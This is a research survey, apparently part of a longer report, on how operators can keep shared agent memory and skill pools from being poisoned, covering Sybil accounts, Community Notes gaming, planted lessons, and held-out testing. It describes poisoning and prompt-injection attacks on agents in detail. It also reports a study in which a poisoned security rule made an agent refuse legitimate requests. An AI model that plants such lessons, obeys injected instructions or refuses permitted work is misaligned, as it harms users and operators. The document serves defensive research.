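Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, sorted the defences into certifying identities, testing resources, and using social networks. Certification is the most direct. An employer that gives each worker one login can count logins as people, unless workers collude or someone steals their credentials. A public service could ask for identity documents, but this would reduce privacy and disadvantage people who don't have them. Another proposal is the "pseudonym party", where people collect credentials in person at the same time, so nobody can attend twice.

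Most public services choose something cheaper, such as a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show why this often costs an attacker less than it seems to. Suppose a phone number costs $K$ and can support up to $m$ accounts, each of which also has its own cost $c$. The cost of $g$ accounts is then

$$K\left\lceil \frac{g}{m} \right\rceil + gc$$

instead of the $g(K+c)$ that the service may have in mind. Maleki and colleagues applied the idea to published prices for verifying Google accounts. If each of 60 accounts needed its own verification, the total would be $8.74. With five accounts on each SIM card, it would fall to between $2.02 and $5.38, depending on the price of the cards. The service would therefore overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

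These prices date from 2013 and 2014, and Maleki and colleagues present them as an illustration, but they suggest that the cost of entry does little to protect a rule that requires three users. Three accounts would cost about 44 cents even if the attacker paid for each one separately. A small charge per account matters much more when an attack needs thousands of accounts.

A limit on accounts per phone number can work better than a higher price. In the version with the more expensive SIM cards, a limit of three accounts per number raised the attacker's cost back to $8.74 without affecting an honest user with one account. Raising the price of a single verification by a cent would have cost that user a cent and the attacker nothing. The limit inconveniences people who need several accounts on one number.

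Operators can also require accounts to reach a certain age before their reports count. This stops someone from opening three accounts and planting a lesson the same afternoon, but a patient attacker can open them in advance. The rule also excludes honest newcomers. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Friedman and Resnick found that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new names are easy to create, because anyone with a bad record can start again under a new one.

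### Grouping linked contributors

An operator can try to identify which accounts belong together instead of preventing extra ones. Sharing phone numbers among accounts makes them cheaper to create, but it can also reveal that they are linked. In the Google data that Maleki and colleagues used, 58% of the abusive accounts were on phone numbers with five or more accounts. Payment cards, network addresses and upload times could provide similar links. None of these links proves common control, since everyone in an office may share a network address.

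Merging those colleagues into one group may still be reasonable. If ten employees of one company report that a server uses an unusual port, they are probably all describing the same server. For a lesson meant for every company, their reports should count as close to a single source.

Some older methods use a map of who trusts whom. They rely on honest members having many links to each other and few to fake accounts, so that trust spreading outward from known honest members mostly stays among honest ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that attacks from the edge of the network can defeat these methods. They would also be hard to apply to a pool of agent sessions, because people who upload logs usually have no reason to record whom they trust.

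Chen and colleagues tested a simple form of grouping as a defense against their own attack. Their promotion gate accepts a pattern only if its supporting sessions come from at least three users and at least three clusters of linked accounts. It also rejects a pattern if one contributor or cluster supplies most of the support, and it lowers the score of sessions whose text overlaps heavily. With three planted sessions in a pool of 30, the gate blocked all 25 planted candidates. It accepted the one genuine pattern they tested, which had five supporting sessions from varied sources.

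The result shows that the gate follows its rules, but little more. All 25 candidates concerned the same harm, a data leak, and each had support from only one cluster, so the rules rejected it automatically. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the sessions were already correctly grouped by candidate pattern. They call the test preliminary and acknowledge that coordinated Sybil identities may imitate diversity. A single accepted control is almost no evidence of how often the gate would reject true lessons.

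The gate also wouldn't stop a misleading message in a popular package, because the users who run into it are in different clusters. To count their reports as one source, the operator would have to trace each report to the package as well as to the account.

### Reputation and patient attackers

Another option is to give more weight to contributors with a good record. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, a single-author preprint, describes a memory system that keeps a trust score for each agent that writes to it. In the tested version, the score is

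$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ grows with good behaviour and $\beta$ with bad. An agent starts with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, for a score of 0.667, and the system blocks its writes if the score drops below 0.3.

In a simulation with 200 operations per agent, honest agents reached a score of 0.945, while an agent that misbehaved from the start ended at 0.048. The hardest case was a "sleeper" agent, which behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for the next 100. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, which Bhardwaj counts as a detection.

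The sleeper's score would fall below 0.3 far too late to stop a planted lesson. If every bad write lowered the score by adding the same amount to $\beta$, the reported figures imply that the sleeper made about 77 bad writes before its score fell that low. Many promotion rules require only three writes, and after three bad ones its score would still have been about 0.84, well above that of an honest newcomer. Raising the threshold enough to catch the sleeper at that point would exclude every new contributor.

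The score also falls only if the system detects a bad write. The sleeper contradicted existing content, which made it detectable. A false lesson about a tool nobody else has used contradicts nothing, so an attacker could plant it without losing any reputation.

If contributors can rate or confirm each other, one person's accounts can also raise each other's reputation scores. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function, meaning one that treats all identities alike, can resist this. Some asymmetric functions can, which favours starting from a few contributors the operator already knows and measuring everyone else's standing from there. A good record would then be one reason to believe a report, but several reports from one person would still count as one source.

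### Agreement among people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its favourable ratings come from people who tend to disagree with each other about other notes, no matter how many such ratings it has.

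Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the method. The algorithm models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the user tends to be. The terms $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a single scale, which the algorithm infers from past ratings and which usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the support that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains, and a note must score above about 0.40 on it to appear publicly.

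If a thousand users on one side rate a note as helpful, the algorithm can attribute their support to their shared viewpoint, $f_u f_n$, so $i_n$ stays low. When users on the other side also rate it as helpful, a shared viewpoint no longer explains the ratings, and $i_n$ rises. One person therefore gains little by rating a note from many similar accounts.

However, an account's position on the scale depends entirely on its past ratings, which its owner chooses. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to appear to hold different views, and the accounts' positions ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. For 7.0% of notes with below-median scores, they calculated that fewer than ten further ratings from such accounts would push the note over the threshold. The abstract gives 10.7%, but that figure assumes accounts can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a wider range than the simulated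 accounts reached.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. For each note, the algorithm in effect fits a line to the ratings plotted against the raters' positions, and $i_n$ is the line's height at the centre of the scale. If all the supporters are on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on that side tilts the line and raises it at the centre. An attacker could exploit this effect, which the formula's designers didn't intend.

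Selvam and colleagues estimate that using ten ratings to move one note would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans. They tested only the core algorithm, on copies of public data. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and a note that becomes visible attracts new ratings that may push it back down. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in its reputation, but they are reporting a weakness in it.

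They also added a defence, which X now uses. The system recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate. Under their cost model, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts if X asked a random 1% of users. They don't report how well the deployed version works.

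Choosing checkers at random seems more useful for agent lessons than the formula. Suppose an attacker has three accounts in a pool of 1,000. If the operator waits for volunteers, those three can provide all the support a lesson needs. If the operator instead asks five randomly chosen accounts to check the lesson, the chance that the attacker controls any of them is about 1.5%. The method works only if the chosen contributors have the right tools and are able to check the lesson.

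The formula would be harder to transfer. Community Notes can infer people's positions from more than 130 million ratings by over a million raters, while SkillClaw's test had eight users. It is also unclear what should replace political orientation. An operator could look for agreement between users with different employers, operating systems or models, but an attacker could try to place an account in each group, whichever distinction the operator chose.

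### True lessons with only one source

Every requirement for diverse support also holds back some true lessons. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, estimated this loss by running X's published algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings, it missed 30% to 40% in the most favourable conditions and more than 80% when raters varied widely in how generous they were.

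Because the raters in these tests were honest, much of the loss came from having too little evidence about each note. Most lessons in a shared pool would have the same problem, because few users work with any one tool.

Attackers can also exploit a requirement for agreement to suppress useful information. In the simulations, coordinated raters who marked down helpful notes of one political leaning could block nearly all of those notes once the group made up 5% to 20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Notes of the other leaning were hardly affected. A promotion gate that counts objections as well as support could have the same weakness, and an attacker might use it to keep a true security warning out of everyone's skills.

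On X itself, only 8.3% of submitted notes had reached "helpful" status by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Such a system can therefore be slow and selective, though the 8.3% doesn't measure its error rate, since many of the other notes presumably deserved to stay hidden.

Among genuine lessons, a three-user rule mainly holds back those about rare problems. If each of 100 users has a 1% chance of meeting a certain fault, the chance that three or more of them will meet it is only about 8%. The rule would usually hold back the correct fix, however well the one or two affected users documented it. But an attacker with three accounts can satisfy the rule at any time by using each account to report an invented fault in the same tool.

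An operator can reduce the loss by letting a lesson apply only where it arose. If one company's agents discover that its server uses an unusual port, they can use that lesson immediately, and nobody else needs it. A fix for a rare fault in a public package is harder to handle, because other users would benefit from it but may never produce enough independent reports to support it.

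## Testing whether a lesson holds in other contexts

A lesson that only one person reports may still be right, and an operator can sometimes check it by trying it. If one user reports a fix for a rare fault in a package, an agent can reproduce the fault and apply the fix. The result doesn't depend on how many reports there were or whether they came from different people.

Most lessons are harder to check because they only change the odds of success. Advice to confirm that an input file exists won't make every task succeed, and a task that succeeds after following it might have succeeded anyway. To find out whether such a lesson helps, an operator has to compare runs that use it with runs that don't.

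### Two meanings of consistency

One test of consistency is whether a pattern appears in varied records. pskoett's rule applies this test by requiring two distinct tasks. A second test is whether the lesson improves results on tasks its contributors did not choose. An attacker who writes the records can make them varied, as in the planted sessions of Chen and colleagues. Improvement on someone else's tasks is harder to fake because the lesson has to work on them.

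A test of the second kind takes five steps:

1. State the lesson and its scope: what the agent should do, in which tasks, and what this should improve.
2. Choose held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in producing the lesson and that its contributors did not supply.
3. Run the tasks with and without the lesson, and keep the model, the tools and all other lessons the same.
4. Compare side effects as well as success, such as files deleted, addresses contacted, requests refused and steps taken.
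5. Look for counterexamples, which are tasks that resemble the lesson's own examples but where following it should fail.

SkillClaw's nightly comparison covers only part of this, because a contributor who uploads sessions may also be supplying some of the test tasks.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks without a lesson, and the operator wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. The usual formula for the number of tasks in each arm (with the lesson and without it) is

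$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the first bracket is $(1.96+0.84)^2 \approx 7.84$. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.21)}{0.01} \approx 350$$

or about 700 runs in total. A rise to 80% would need only about 80 tasks in each arm, and a rise to 65% would need nearly 1,500. With 60 tasks in each arm, the operator could reliably detect only a rise of about 22 points.

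Using the same tasks in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the lesson turned failure into success on 15% of tasks and success into failure on 5%, the operator would need about 155 tasks, or 310 runs. Pairing also lets the operator see which tasks the lesson broke. But the reduction is this large only if an agent usually gets the same result when it repeats a task. If repeated runs vary as much as runs on different tasks do, the operator would again need about 350 tasks.

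Stating the scope can matter even more. If the lesson applied to only one in ten of the test tasks, a ten-point rise on those tasks would be a one-point rise overall, and the comparison would need about 37,500 tasks in each arm. An operator should therefore test a lesson about spreadsheets on spreadsheet tasks. (Some tasks just outside the scope are also necessary, for a reason that the attacks below make clear.)

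The number of runs needed to detect a side effect depends on how often it occurs. If a lesson makes the agent contact an unfamiliar server every time, a few runs will show it, if somebody logs the addresses. An occasional harm is much harder to rule out. After 350 runs without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%.

### Lessons that are right only where they were learned

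*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily an attacker can plant a lesson that fits the examples it came from but fails elsewhere. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits ten cases in conversation, each with a problem, a solution and a plausible but severe consequence of handling the problem differently. The agent then reflects on its recent history and writes general rules.

In the travel example, the cases described trips that ended in disaster because nobody had checked the forecast. The agent concluded that it must check the weather before any booking, and later did so for an urgent flight to an indoor business meeting. In medicine, an agent learned to favour whichever diagnosis had the most serious consequences. It then chose dengue fever for a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya.

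The paper calls such cases locally correct, which seems generous, since the disasters are invented and nothing in the record could confirm them. But no sentence in these cases is an obvious lie or a harmful instruction, and the general rules sound prudent.

With GPT-4o in a simple agent, the results were:

| Test | No memory | Ordinary lessons | Planted lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 350 questions | 82.6% | 91.4% | 40.3% |
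| Medicine, 350 questions | 84.3% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
| Tool use, 114 requests | 93.9% | 98.2% | 86.8% |

Even a small held-out test would catch the first two. Fifteen to 20 tasks in each arm should be enough to detect a fall from 91% to 40%. In tool use, the damage was mostly extra steps, with the average rising from 1.18 to 2.87. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, success on tool requests fell only from 100% to 96.5%, while the number of steps more than doubled. An operator who measured only success might well approve that lesson.

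When Wang, Lou and colleagues submitted only problems and solutions, the planted rule took effect on 14.6% of math questions, compared with 59.1% when they included the threatened consequences. The attack was weak when planted cases were a small share of the batch the agent reflected on, and grew much stronger as the share approached 100%. The share probably mattered here because the planted method did not apply in the ordinary cases, which made them evidence about the rule's scope. Most of the clean sessions in the trials of Chen and colleagues did not provide such evidence.

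A language model that audited inputs and memories for harm and errors reduced the attack's success rate on math from 59.1% to 40.3%. It held four other attacks below 15% because they contained something it could recognise. Two defences aimed at the faulty generalisation reduced the math rate further. It fell to 37.4% when the agent searched for a wider range of cases before adopting a rule, and to 28.9% when several independent agents debated the rule first. Both defences still rely on agents' judgement of the rule. Wang, Lou and colleagues did not run held-out tasks with and without the rule before adoption, which would have measured its effect directly.

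### Real successes chosen by an attacker

The attack in *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only runs that really succeeded. The attacker wants a skill to apply some behaviour too widely. They start with genuine runs and keep those in which the behaviour occurs naturally, changes the output and meets the task's requirements. They then attach a note to each run that credits the behaviour for the success, and pick runs from several categories of task so that the behaviour looks generally useful.

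One of the tests is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. The rule that it follows whenever it uses only words from the first works for some pairs but fails for "the nurse was called by the pilot" and "the nurse called the pilot". A collection containing only pairs where the rule works would support it perfectly.

Zhang, He and colleagues supplied 15 chosen runs to each of two systems that turn experience into skills, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model:

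| Test | AutoSkill, benign runs | AutoSkill, chosen runs | Trace2Skill, benign runs | Trace2Skill, chosen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 94% | 24% | 92% | 13% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 80% | 58% | 79% | 4% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 54% | 44% | 54% | 36% |

Each question in the first two tests has only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 4% means the agent gave the opposite of the correct answer to nearly every question. The effect was much weaker on code. The 95.7% success rate in the paper's abstract is the best of the six results.

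Organising the attack's runs across categories seems to have mattered a great deal in at least one setting. On the first test with AutoSkill, accuracy was 24% under the full attack and 96% when Zhang, He and colleagues turned off that step. Removing the explanatory notes also brought accuracy back to 96%. On the coding test, neither change made much difference. Still, the first result is a reason to be wary of rules that treat a lesson's appearance in different tasks as a sign that it is sound, because here the attacker arranged that appearance.

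This attacker is unusually powerful because they selected and annotated every run used to create the skill, whereas a contributor to a shared pool can't choose what others upload. The test questions also came from categories related to the target behaviour, so the damage to an agent's general work would probably be smaller.

Whether a comparison would catch a skill that an attacker planted through selected successes depends on the held-out tasks. If the operator drew them from those same successes, the skill would do well, because the attacker picked cases where the behaviour works. Tasks near the edge of the lesson's scope would expose it quickly.

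The paper also tests the attack by Chen and colleagues. In nine attempts on Trace2Skill, the attack never got a complete planted behaviour into the skill, compared with 61.5% of 600 trials in the original paper. The two sets of trials used different models and planted behaviours, and in a later comparison in the same paper, the attack often succeeded on some tasks. Success rates for these attacks seem to depend heavily on the setup.

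### A defence that learned to refuse legitimate work

An overly cautious lesson can also do harm. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studied SED, a system that learns security rules from attacks. A judge reads each run, and if it finds that the agent did something harmful, a language model writes a rule to prevent a repeat. SED stores the rule and applies it to later requests.

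Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content that an agent read in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent followed the instruction and added an outsider to a private channel. The judge recognised the harm. SED should have learned to ignore requests for membership changes that come from untrusted content, but it often learned to treat membership changes themselves as suspect.

They then compared this SED with a clean one that had learned from ordinary operation, including one unrelated attack. Over ten repetitions, the clean version completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, while the poisoned version completed 18 of 50. Both versions completed every unrelated task. The poisoned version's rule also worked as intended against the original attack, which failed in all 60 attempts.

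An operator who tested this rule only against the attack and a sample of unrelated work would have found nothing wrong, because the problem appears only with legitimate requests that closely resemble the attack. The held-out tasks therefore need to include some that are very similar to the case that produced the lesson.

The attack needed only one episode, and further episodes did not broaden the rule. Requiring three occurrences would have delayed the attack, but three genuine, successful attacks would presumably have met that requirement.

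Noor and Jiang tried two ways of keeping new rules narrow. One gave the model that writes the rules a legitimate request similar to the attack, as a matched counterexample. The other, a broadness check, worked before SED saved the rule:

1. A model generated eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action.
2. The check looked for a missing condition about who was asking, and for signs that the rule would refuse the generated requests.
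3. If the rule was too broad, the model rewrote it, at most twice.
4. The check accepted a rewritten rule if it was narrow enough and still caught the original attack. If no version met both conditions, SED kept the narrowest one that still caught the attack.

In a second batch of runs, the agent completed 52% of legitimate requests with the poisoned rule, 82% after the counterexample and 88% after the broadness check. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 44%, 72% and 60%, so neither method was consistently better. The attack stayed blocked under both methods, but neither got the agent to complete every legitimate request. The broadness check left 15 rules unchanged because they were already narrow, and narrowed nine of the other ten. Even when a rule contained the right exception, the agent sometimes applied it too cautiously and refused legitimate requests. Reading a rule,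 or asking a model what it would refuse, therefore can't fully replace running the agent with that rule.

The attack works only on agents that obey the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never obeyed it in 16 attempts each, so SED had no harmful run to learn from. The same overcaution can also arise without an attacker. The judge sometimes classified legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful, and SED could then learn a restrictive rule from these mistakes. Noor and Jiang observed this in individual cases and did not measure how often it happens.

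### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

A lesson may pass a careful test and then deteriorate as the system revises it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied this with no attacker and with correct experience. They took 19 ARC-AGI problems (puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids) that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then went through them repeatedly, and after each problem it updated its written lessons using the correct solution. By the tenth round it solved only about 53% of them. (The abstract says that it failed on 54%, but the body of the paper shows accuracy falling to about that level.)

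Zhang, Lin and colleagues selected problems the model had already solved, so accuracy started at 100% and the fall looks larger than it was. On a wider set of 33 problems that the model solved at least once in ten tries, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of writing lessons and 38.5% after ten. That 20-point loss is still serious. Selection also can't explain all of the fall in the smaller set, because accuracy there stayed at 100% when the model wrote its lessons from all 19 problems at once.

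Newer models showed a similar pattern when a coding agent managed its own memory. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory and 58% with it, but had dropped to 48% by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% without memory to 40% with it, then fell to 18%, below where it started. All of these memories would have passed a test at their peak. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and the operator needs to test again after the memory is substantially rewritten.

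Zhang, Lin and colleagues also separated the ways in which updating does damage. They gave GPT-5.4 the same experience in the same order but restricted how it could update its lessons:

| Method of updating | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with existing ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with existing ones hidden | 70.0% |
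| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Raw records did best here. They can't replace lessons indefinitely because they keep accumulating, but they let an operator rewrite a lesson from the original evidence. Without them, the damaged lesson may be the only evidence left.

The paper also gives a small example of testing one lesson at a time. An agent's memory for a simulated online shop had grown less useful as it grew larger. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed a single stored workflow, the agent completed more purchases, because the workflow had led it to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought the item. Testing a whole batch of lessons takes less work than testing each one, but the benefit of the good lessons can hide the harm done by a bad one.

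These results make poor performance a weak sign of poisoning. If an agent does worse after a month of learning, an attacker may be responsible, or the system may have rewritten its lessons too many times. Telling these causes apart requires comparing the poisoned memory with a clean one that has gone through the same number of updates, rather than with no memory.

### What stored outcome checks add

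Few operators will do 700 runs for every lesson. They can instead judge the outcome of each ordinary run and let that judgement affect what the system learns. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from A-MemGuard, takes this approach. After each task, a language model acting as verifier scores whether the run completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the approach would generalise. The verifier sees only what the agent could see, such as error messages and public test results.

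MemGuard combines these scores into a reward between 0 and 1, along with a measure of confidence. A candidate lesson becomes active only if the reward is at least 0.70 and the confidence at least 0.60. Lessons from failed runs go into a separate store as warnings. MemGuard keeps each lesson's scores and later uses them to rank lessons, settle conflicts between them and retire weak ones.

Keeping the verifier's scores helped more than using them once to filter new lessons. With Qwen-3.5-Plus on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the agent succeeded on 44.2% of tasks without memory, 50.5% with ReasoningBank, 52.0% with the verifier used only as a filter, and 58.4% with the full system. The full system outperformed the filter-only version in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by margins ranging from 1.1 points to the 6.4 points seen here.

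Wang, Dong and colleagues compared almost 52,000 of the verifier's decisions with the benchmarks' own results and found that it wrongly accepted about 9% of failures. In a separate audit, MemGuard's later checks stopped 38 of 60 wrongly accepted lessons from becoming active. MemGuard also lost less performance than the simple filter when 30% of the verifier's labels were randomly wrong. But an attacker's errors are not random, and Wang, Dong and colleagues say they offer no guarantee against errors that someone causes deliberately.

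A more basic limitation is that a harmful run can do well on all four points. A planted session could install a package from the attacker's registry and still complete the task correctly, with evidence that supports the result, commands that worked, and an approach that would work elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that a poisoned skill could stay useful. A harmful lesson might even raise the success rate from 60% to 70% because the rest of its advice is good.

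The operator has to catch this by comparing side effects. If agents contact an unfamiliar registry in every run with the lesson and in none without it, the operator has a clear reason to stop, regardless of the success rate. Skipped checks leave no such trace, so the operator has to record which checks normally run and notice when one is missing.

MemGuard's scores also measure how whole runs went, not how much each lesson contributed. If an agent loads five lessons and succeeds, some of the five may have had no effect. MemGuard raises a lesson's rank when agents reuse it successfully, so a useless or harmful lesson could rise because it was loaded for tasks that would have succeeded anyway.

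### Lessons that produce their own evidence

After a system adopts a lesson, sessions in which agents follow it look like new support for it, and they can soon outnumber the records that led to its adoption. Suppose a shared pool receives 100 package-installation sessions a week, and 60 of them succeed whichever registry the agent uses. An attacker plants three sessions that lead the system to adopt a lesson to use the attacker's registry. If every agent follows the lesson, the pool gains 60 successful sessions a week that appear to support it, or 240 after four weeks.

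These records come from honest people with separate accounts doing different work, so they would satisfy a requirement for independent users. Contrary evidence also disappears, because nobody installs packages the old way any more. The planted sessions had to sway the system's decision only once, and after that the system could keep confirming that decision.

None of these experiments measures the whole loop, but two show parts of it. In the two-session test by Gadgil and colleagues, harmful code from the first session seemed to encourage more harmful code in the second. In the experiment on updating lessons, hiding the existing lessons while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%. This suggests that old lessons biased how the model read new evidence, although it doesn't show that acting on a lesson creates false support for it.

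Runs without the lesson break the loop because they show what would have happened otherwise. In the registry example, those runs would also succeed 60% of the time, so the lesson would add nothing despite its 240 supporting sessions. The system could keep collecting this evidence after adoption by randomly withholding the lesson in, say, 10% of the relevant sessions. With this split, detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% would take about 207 sessions without the lesson and 1,860 with it, or about 21 weeks at ten sessions a week without the lesson. An even split would take about seven weeks, but half the users would go without a lesson that might be helping them.

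The software should decide at random whether to load the lesson. If agents decide, they will probably load it for tasks it suits, and the tasks done with the lesson will differ from those done without it. The operator should also judge outcomes independently of what contributors report. Otherwise, an attacker with several accounts could report failure whenever the lesson was absent.

Sessions that used the lesson can still show whether it works, but they shouldn't be counted as new discoveries of it. Better evidence comes from an agent that arrives at the same practice without the lesson, provided it didn't pick the practice up from something an earlier session left behind. For example, if an earlier session had already written the new registry into the project's settings, an agent without the lesson would use it too. The comparison therefore needs a clean copy of the project and an agent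 that hasn't loaded the lesson.

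## Deciding whether to adopt a lesson, and undoing mistakes

After these checks, an operator may know that a pattern's support comes from one cluster of linked accounts, that its wording looks ordinary, and that agents did slightly better with it on held-out tasks. These results don't settle whether somebody planted the pattern. The operator has to adopt it as a lesson, hold it for more evidence, or reject it. The right choice depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

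### A worked decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of candidate patterns are planted and the rest are genuine, and that support from a single cluster is four times as common among planted patterns as among genuine ones. The odds that a pattern is planted start at 1 to 99. Single-cluster support raises them to 4 to 99, a probability of 4/103, or about 3.9%.

Let a genuine lesson gain one unit and a planted one cost $h$ units. If $p$ is the probability that the pattern is planted, adopting it is worthwhile when

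$$(1-p) > ph, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{1}{1+h}$$

The operator could also postpone adopting the lesson and run another check. Suppose 80% of genuine lessons and 10% of planted ones would pass, and the operator adopts only those that pass.

| | Planted lesson costs 50 | Planted lesson costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable probability of planting | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Expected gain from adopting, before the cluster evidence | +0.49 | +0.94 |
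| Expected gain from adopting, after it | −0.98 | +0.77 |
| Expected gain from checking first, after it | +0.57 | +0.75 |

When a planted lesson does 50 times as much harm as a genuine one does good, adopting the lesson would be worthwhile without the cluster evidence but not with it. Holding the lesson for the check is still better than rejecting it outright. When the harm is only 5 times the benefit, the operator should adopt the lesson immediately, because the check would do more harm by turning away genuine lessons than good by catching planted ones, even if running it took no resources.

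The calculation treats every genuine lesson as useful, but some are wrong, so the gain from adopting a lesson is smaller than the table shows.

### Signals with a common cause, and an unknown base rate

Once the operator knows that the support comes from one cluster, the timing and wording of the reports may add no evidence, because ten colleagues who hit the same fault would also report it on the same afternoon, probably in similar words. The probability would then stay at 3.9%. If the operator multiplied in the same-afternoon timing (three times as common among planted patterns) and the similar wording (twice as common) anyway, the odds would become 24 to 99, or 19.5%. The operator would then reject even the lesson with limited harm.

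Multiplying favourable signals is more dangerous, because one careful attacker can arrange them all. Suppose that separate accounts, different tasks and varied wording are each half as common among planted patterns as among genuine ones. If the operator treated the three signals as independent, they would lower the probability of planting from 1% to about 0.13%. That would be enough to justify adopting a lesson that could do almost 800 times as much harm if planted as good if genuine. The operator needs to know how often the signals occur together in each group, which would take a collection of known planted and genuine patterns.

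The 1% starting figure is also a guess. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, or about 0.16%. That figure counts finished skills that somebody recognised as malicious, so it is a poor guide to the rate among candidate patterns in a pool. If 0.16% were the right starting point, the same cluster evidence would give a probability of only 0.6%, and adopting the riskier lesson would be worthwhile. The decision reverses at a base rate of about 0.5%, and few operators could tell whether their own rate is above or below that. The rate probably rises as a pool gains users and becomes more worth attacking, and it is presumably higher for lessons about installing software than for lessons about checking files.

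### Matching the standard of proof to the harm

An operator usually knows more about what a lesson could make an agent do than about the chance that someone planted it. The standard of proof should therefore depend mainly on the possible harm. No experiment has established the right standards, but they might look like this:

| Lesson | Likely harm if planted | Evidence before adoption |
|---|---|---|
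| Confirm that an input file exists | An extra step | One verified success |
| Refuse a type of request | Legitimate work stops | Tests on legitimate requests that resemble the attack |
| Skip a slow safety check | Errors that nobody notices | Agreement from whoever is responsible for the check |
| Install packages from a different registry | An attacker's code on many machines | Confirmation from the project's maintainers, however many sessions agree |

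The operator should classify a lesson by the actions it could lead to, because an attacker can describe a change of registry as a way to speed up installation. The operator should also reclassify the lesson after every revision, since an edit can add a dangerous step to a harmless lesson.

### Adopting a lesson in stages

An operator can also reduce the harm from a bad lesson by limiting where it applies. If a lesson at first applies only to the account that produced it, an attacker who uploads planted sessions affects only their own agent. This gives less protection to an honest user whose agent learned from a misleading web page, because the lesson still applies to that user's account. Success in private use is also weak evidence that a lesson should be shared, because the contributor chose the tasks.

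In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a check at the point where private memory becomes shared. Their system for groups of agents examines a memory when an agent writes it, retrieves it, promotes it to shared memory, or reuses it from another agent. A fixed formula combines eight signs of risk into a score, with 44% of the weight on where the memory came from and how it has spread. The system is stricter about sharing than about use, so a score of 0.34 is enough to block promotion, compared with 0.48 for retrieval.

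On LongMemEval, the full system produced enough correct answers on 73.6% of tasks under attack. Honest agents retrieved a poisoned memory and got the task wrong in 0.9% of their final answers. Without the promotion check, these figures worsened to 60.0% and 14.5%. Removing any one of the other checks did less damage. This makes sense because a poisoned memory can affect every agent once it is shared, instead of just one.

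When there was no attack, the system did little harm to performance, with changes of between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points across ten combinations of model and benchmark. But it updated the trust it assigned to each memory using the benchmark's reference answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have. In another test, removing that feedback lowered its success under attack from 88.4% to 67.7%. Xiong and colleagues also assumed reliable records of origin and, by default, an attacker who didn't know about the guard.

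A lesson can also wait outside the working set until it passes tests. In Shang, Xu and colleagues' *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), agents can't see a new skill until the system activates it. The skill must first pass a format check, a comparison on held-out tasks and a review by a language model. It must then improve the measured performance of the whole set, because two skills that are harmless separately can conflict when used together.

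On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks, a system that accepted every skill improved until the third round and then lost most of its gains. The staged version improved in all five rounds and finished 10 points above the first system's best score, with about a fifth as many skills. But its comparisons used only 14 held-out tasks, far too few to detect a small or occasional harm.

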